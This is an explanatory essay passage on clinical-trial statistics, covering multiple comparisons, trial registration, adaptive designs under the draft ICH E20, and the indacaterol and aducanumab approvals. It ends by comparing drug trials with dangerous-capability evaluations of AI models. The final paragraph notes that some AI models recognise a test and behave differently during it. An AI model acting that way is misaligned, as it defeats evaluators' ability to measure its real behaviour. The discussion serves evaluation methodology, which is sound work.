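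If the company wants to claim success for any of the four treatments without another trial, it can require stronger evidence for each. An error rate of 0.625% per treatment gives a total of about 2.5%. But the stricter threshold makes the trial more likely to miss a treatment that works. A comparison with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the 2.5% level has only about a 77% chance at the 0.625% level.

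Choosing the best performer also exaggerates its benefit, just as picking the lowest-scoring of many checkpoints exaggerates how much hazardous knowledge a model has lost. A trial on new patients corrects this too.

The same problems arise when researchers choose among several outcomes, groups of patients or methods of analysis. ICH therefore advises companies to use one primary outcome in most trials and specify the main features of the analysis in the protocol.

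If only the company and the regulator can see a trial's protocol, outside readers can't tell whether the published outcome was the planned one. Public registration partly solves this. In 2005 leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials.

In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Researchers reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when investigators had to register their trials. The drop is consistent with researchers in the earlier period having chosen favourable outcomes after seeing the data. But standard care also improved between the two periods, which made it harder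 for a new treatment to show a benefit.

### How one trial can do both

Separate trials take time, and the patients who helped choose a dose don't count towards the proof that it works. A "seamless" trial combines the stages. Researchers might begin with several doses, drop some after seeing early results, and continue with the rest. This is one kind of adaptive trial, in which the company plans before the start how early results may change the design. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline, covers only changes planned in advance.

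Even one early look at the results needs an adjustment. If researchers test an ineffective drug at the 2.5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end, it has about a 4% chance of passing at least once. One common method keeps the total at 2.5% by allowing an early success only if luck alone would produce a result at least that strong less than about 0.26% of the time, then using a 2.4% threshold at the end. ICH warns that increasing the number of patients in response to early results can more than double the error rate if researchers then use an ordinary test.

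A company can combine the evidence from two stages with weights it has fixed in advance:

*Z* = √*w* × *Z*₁ + √(1 − *w*) × *Z*₂.

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ measure the strength of the evidence in each stage, in standard errors, and *w* is the weight on the first stage. The second stage uses new patients, so if the drug is ineffective, *Z*₂ has the same distribution whatever the researchers decided after stage one. The combined result therefore keeps its stated error rate.

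If the researchers also chose the best of several doses, they have to correct *Z*₁ for that choice. Suppose the best of four doses has a first-stage result that would have a 1% probability by luck alone. A simple correction multiplies this by four, to 4%, so *Z*₁ is about 1.75. If the result in the new patients would have a 5% probability by luck, *Z*₂ is about 1.64. With equal weights, *Z* is about 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8%, so the dose passes.

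These corrections deal with chance but not with people's behaviour. Doctors who learn that a drug is doing badly may enrol fewer patients or treat them differently. ICH therefore wants an independent committee to examine the early results, with statisticians who have no other role in the trial. The committee normally tells the company only what to do next. Even that can reveal too much, since someone who knows the rule for increasing the number of patients could work out the early result from the new number. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible trial sizes, so that each is consistent with a wide range of early results.

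ICH is more cautious about designs that keep changing patients' chances of receiving each treatment. Suppose half of the first 100 patients receive an ineffective drug, and 40% of the 100 recover. By chance, early results slightly favour the drug, so 80 of the next 100 patients receive it. Meanwhile, better general care has raised the recovery rate to 60%. Over the whole trial, about 52% of patients on the drug recover, compared with 46% of the others. The drug appears to work only because a larger share of its patients joined late, when recovery was more common. Researchers can avoid this by comparing patients who joined at about the same time.

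The draft also asks companies to justify an adaptive design and compare it with simpler ones. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies generally praised the draft but objected that justifying an adaptive trial seemed to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. Their objection is reasonable, because a badly chosen fixed design also wastes patients' time. But every planned change gives the company another opportunity to make an error that won't be visible in the final figures. ICH did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting, where the only final guideline it adopted was on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

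### Indacaterol: the right test and a disputed dose

Novartis used a seamless trial called INHANCE to test indacaterol, an inhaled drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In the first stage, about 800 patients received one of four doses (75, 150, 300 or 600 micrograms), one of two existing drugs, or a placebo. After two weeks, an independent committee compared the results with criteria set in advance. It kept the lowest dose that met them, 150 micrograms, and the next one up, 300.

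The trial continued with those two doses, one of the existing drugs and the placebo. James Donohue and colleagues reported the results for 1,683 patients in 2010. After 12 weeks, patients on either dose could breathe out about 180 millilitres more air in one second than those on the placebo. The probability of getting such a result by luck was below 0.1%, so the result would have passed even the 0.625% cut-off for four doses.

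This was strong evidence that both doses worked, and European regulators approved them in 2009. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for more evidence about the dose. It saw too little extra benefit from the higher doses, so in 2011 it approved 75 micrograms, which the committee had dropped.

The committee correctly followed its rule, which was to look for doses that produced a large enough improvement after two weeks. But the FDA wanted the lowest dose that gave patients most of the benefit, and controlling the error rate couldn't correct that mismatch. E20 now advises companies to finish proper dose-finding trials first and to use an adaptive trial only to settle any remaining uncertainty, such as which of two doses to choose.

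### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two phase 3 trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Together they enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's, who received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The primary outcome was the score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse.

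Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 for futility, meaning they seemed unlikely to succeed. That forecast used data up to the previous December and pooled the two trials on the assumption that the drug worked equally well in both. When Biogen analysed the data that had arrived since, the two trials gave conflicting results. In October 2019, Biogen announced it would seek approval after all.

Samantha Budd Haeberlein and colleagues published the full results in 2022. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on the placebo, a reduction of 22%. In ENGAGE, they declined 0.03 points more.

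The futility stop didn't by itself make EMERGE's result a false positive. ICH recommends futility rules that a company can override without increasing the chance of a false positive, and Biogen used the primary analysis it had planned. It was difficult to decide what to conclude from two trials that were supposed to check each other. If a drug is ineffective, the chance that both trials succeed at the 2.5% level is about 1 in 1,600, while the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 20.

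A simple average of the two results is a benefit of 0.18 points, with a 95% range from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03, which includes zero. The difference between the trials was about twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Biogen had another explanation: it had changed the protocol in 2017 to let more patients receive the full high dose, and EMERGE, which had enrolled patients slightly later, gave more of them that dose for longer. This may be right, but Biogen came up with it after seeing the results. In Sheiner's terms, Biogen had learned something that it still needed to confirm in new patients.

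The FDA instead worked with Biogen on interpreting the data. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the approval. Companies and regulators often consult each other, and ICH encourages them to discuss an adaptive trial while planning it. Here the intensive work began after both knew the results, when each choice about the analysis could favour or hurt the drug. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, although the FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed with its favourable conclusions.

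The advisers met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses and other evidence, can EMERGE be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

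On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the substitute was the reduction in plaques. FDA officials had told the advisers in November that they weren't using plaques in this way, so the committee never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug. Three of the committee's members resigned after the approval.

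The FDA defended its decision by arguing that aducanumab had consistently reduced plaques, with larger reductions at higher doses, and that patients had a fatal disease and few treatments. Accelerated approval let patients use the drug while Biogen ran another trial, which the FDA required, to confirm the benefit.

Later evidence partly supported the FDA's reasoning about plaques. In a 2022 trial with 1,795 people, patients taking lecanemab, another drug that removes plaques, declined 27% less than those on a placebo. But patients on high-dose aducanumab in ENGAGE also lost plaques and did no better than the placebo group. Removing plaques may therefore help in general without being a reliable sign that a particular drug has helped. About a third of patients on high-dose aducanumab also had brain swelling that was visible on scans, usually without symptoms.

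*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of two House of Representatives committees, criticised the approval after an 18-month investigation. It found that the FDA had departed from its own guidance and had not properly documented its contacts with Biogen, as Aboulenein (2022) reported in *Congressional report*. The FDA replied that its officials had acted appropriately, but it had already begun to carry out the recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). In August 2021, the health department's inspector general began a separate inquiry, which examined 24 accelerated approvals and in January 2025 raised concerns about three, including aducanumab.

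In January 2024 Biogen ended the confirming trial before it was finished and gave up aducanumab. More than eight years after the phase 3 trials began, nobody knew whether the drug slowed the disease. It had sold poorly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, severely restricted coverage. Biogen said that its decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

### Differences from tests of AI models

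The drug that patients take after approval is usually the same compound at the same dose as in the trial, but an AI developer may change a model's safeguards and tools within weeks of releasing it.

Most drug trials look for a benefit, so their rules mainly protect against false positives. If researchers find no significant effect, the regulator doesn't approve the drug, and patients keep their existing treatment. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a false negative is usually the more serious error. A strict limit on false positives makes that error more likely, because the developer then needs more evidence before treating a model as dangerous.

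Researchers try to hide who is receiving the drug because patients' expectations can affect how they feel and what they report. Unlike a disease, some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and adding a control group, like the placebo group in a drug trial, wouldn't remove that problem.
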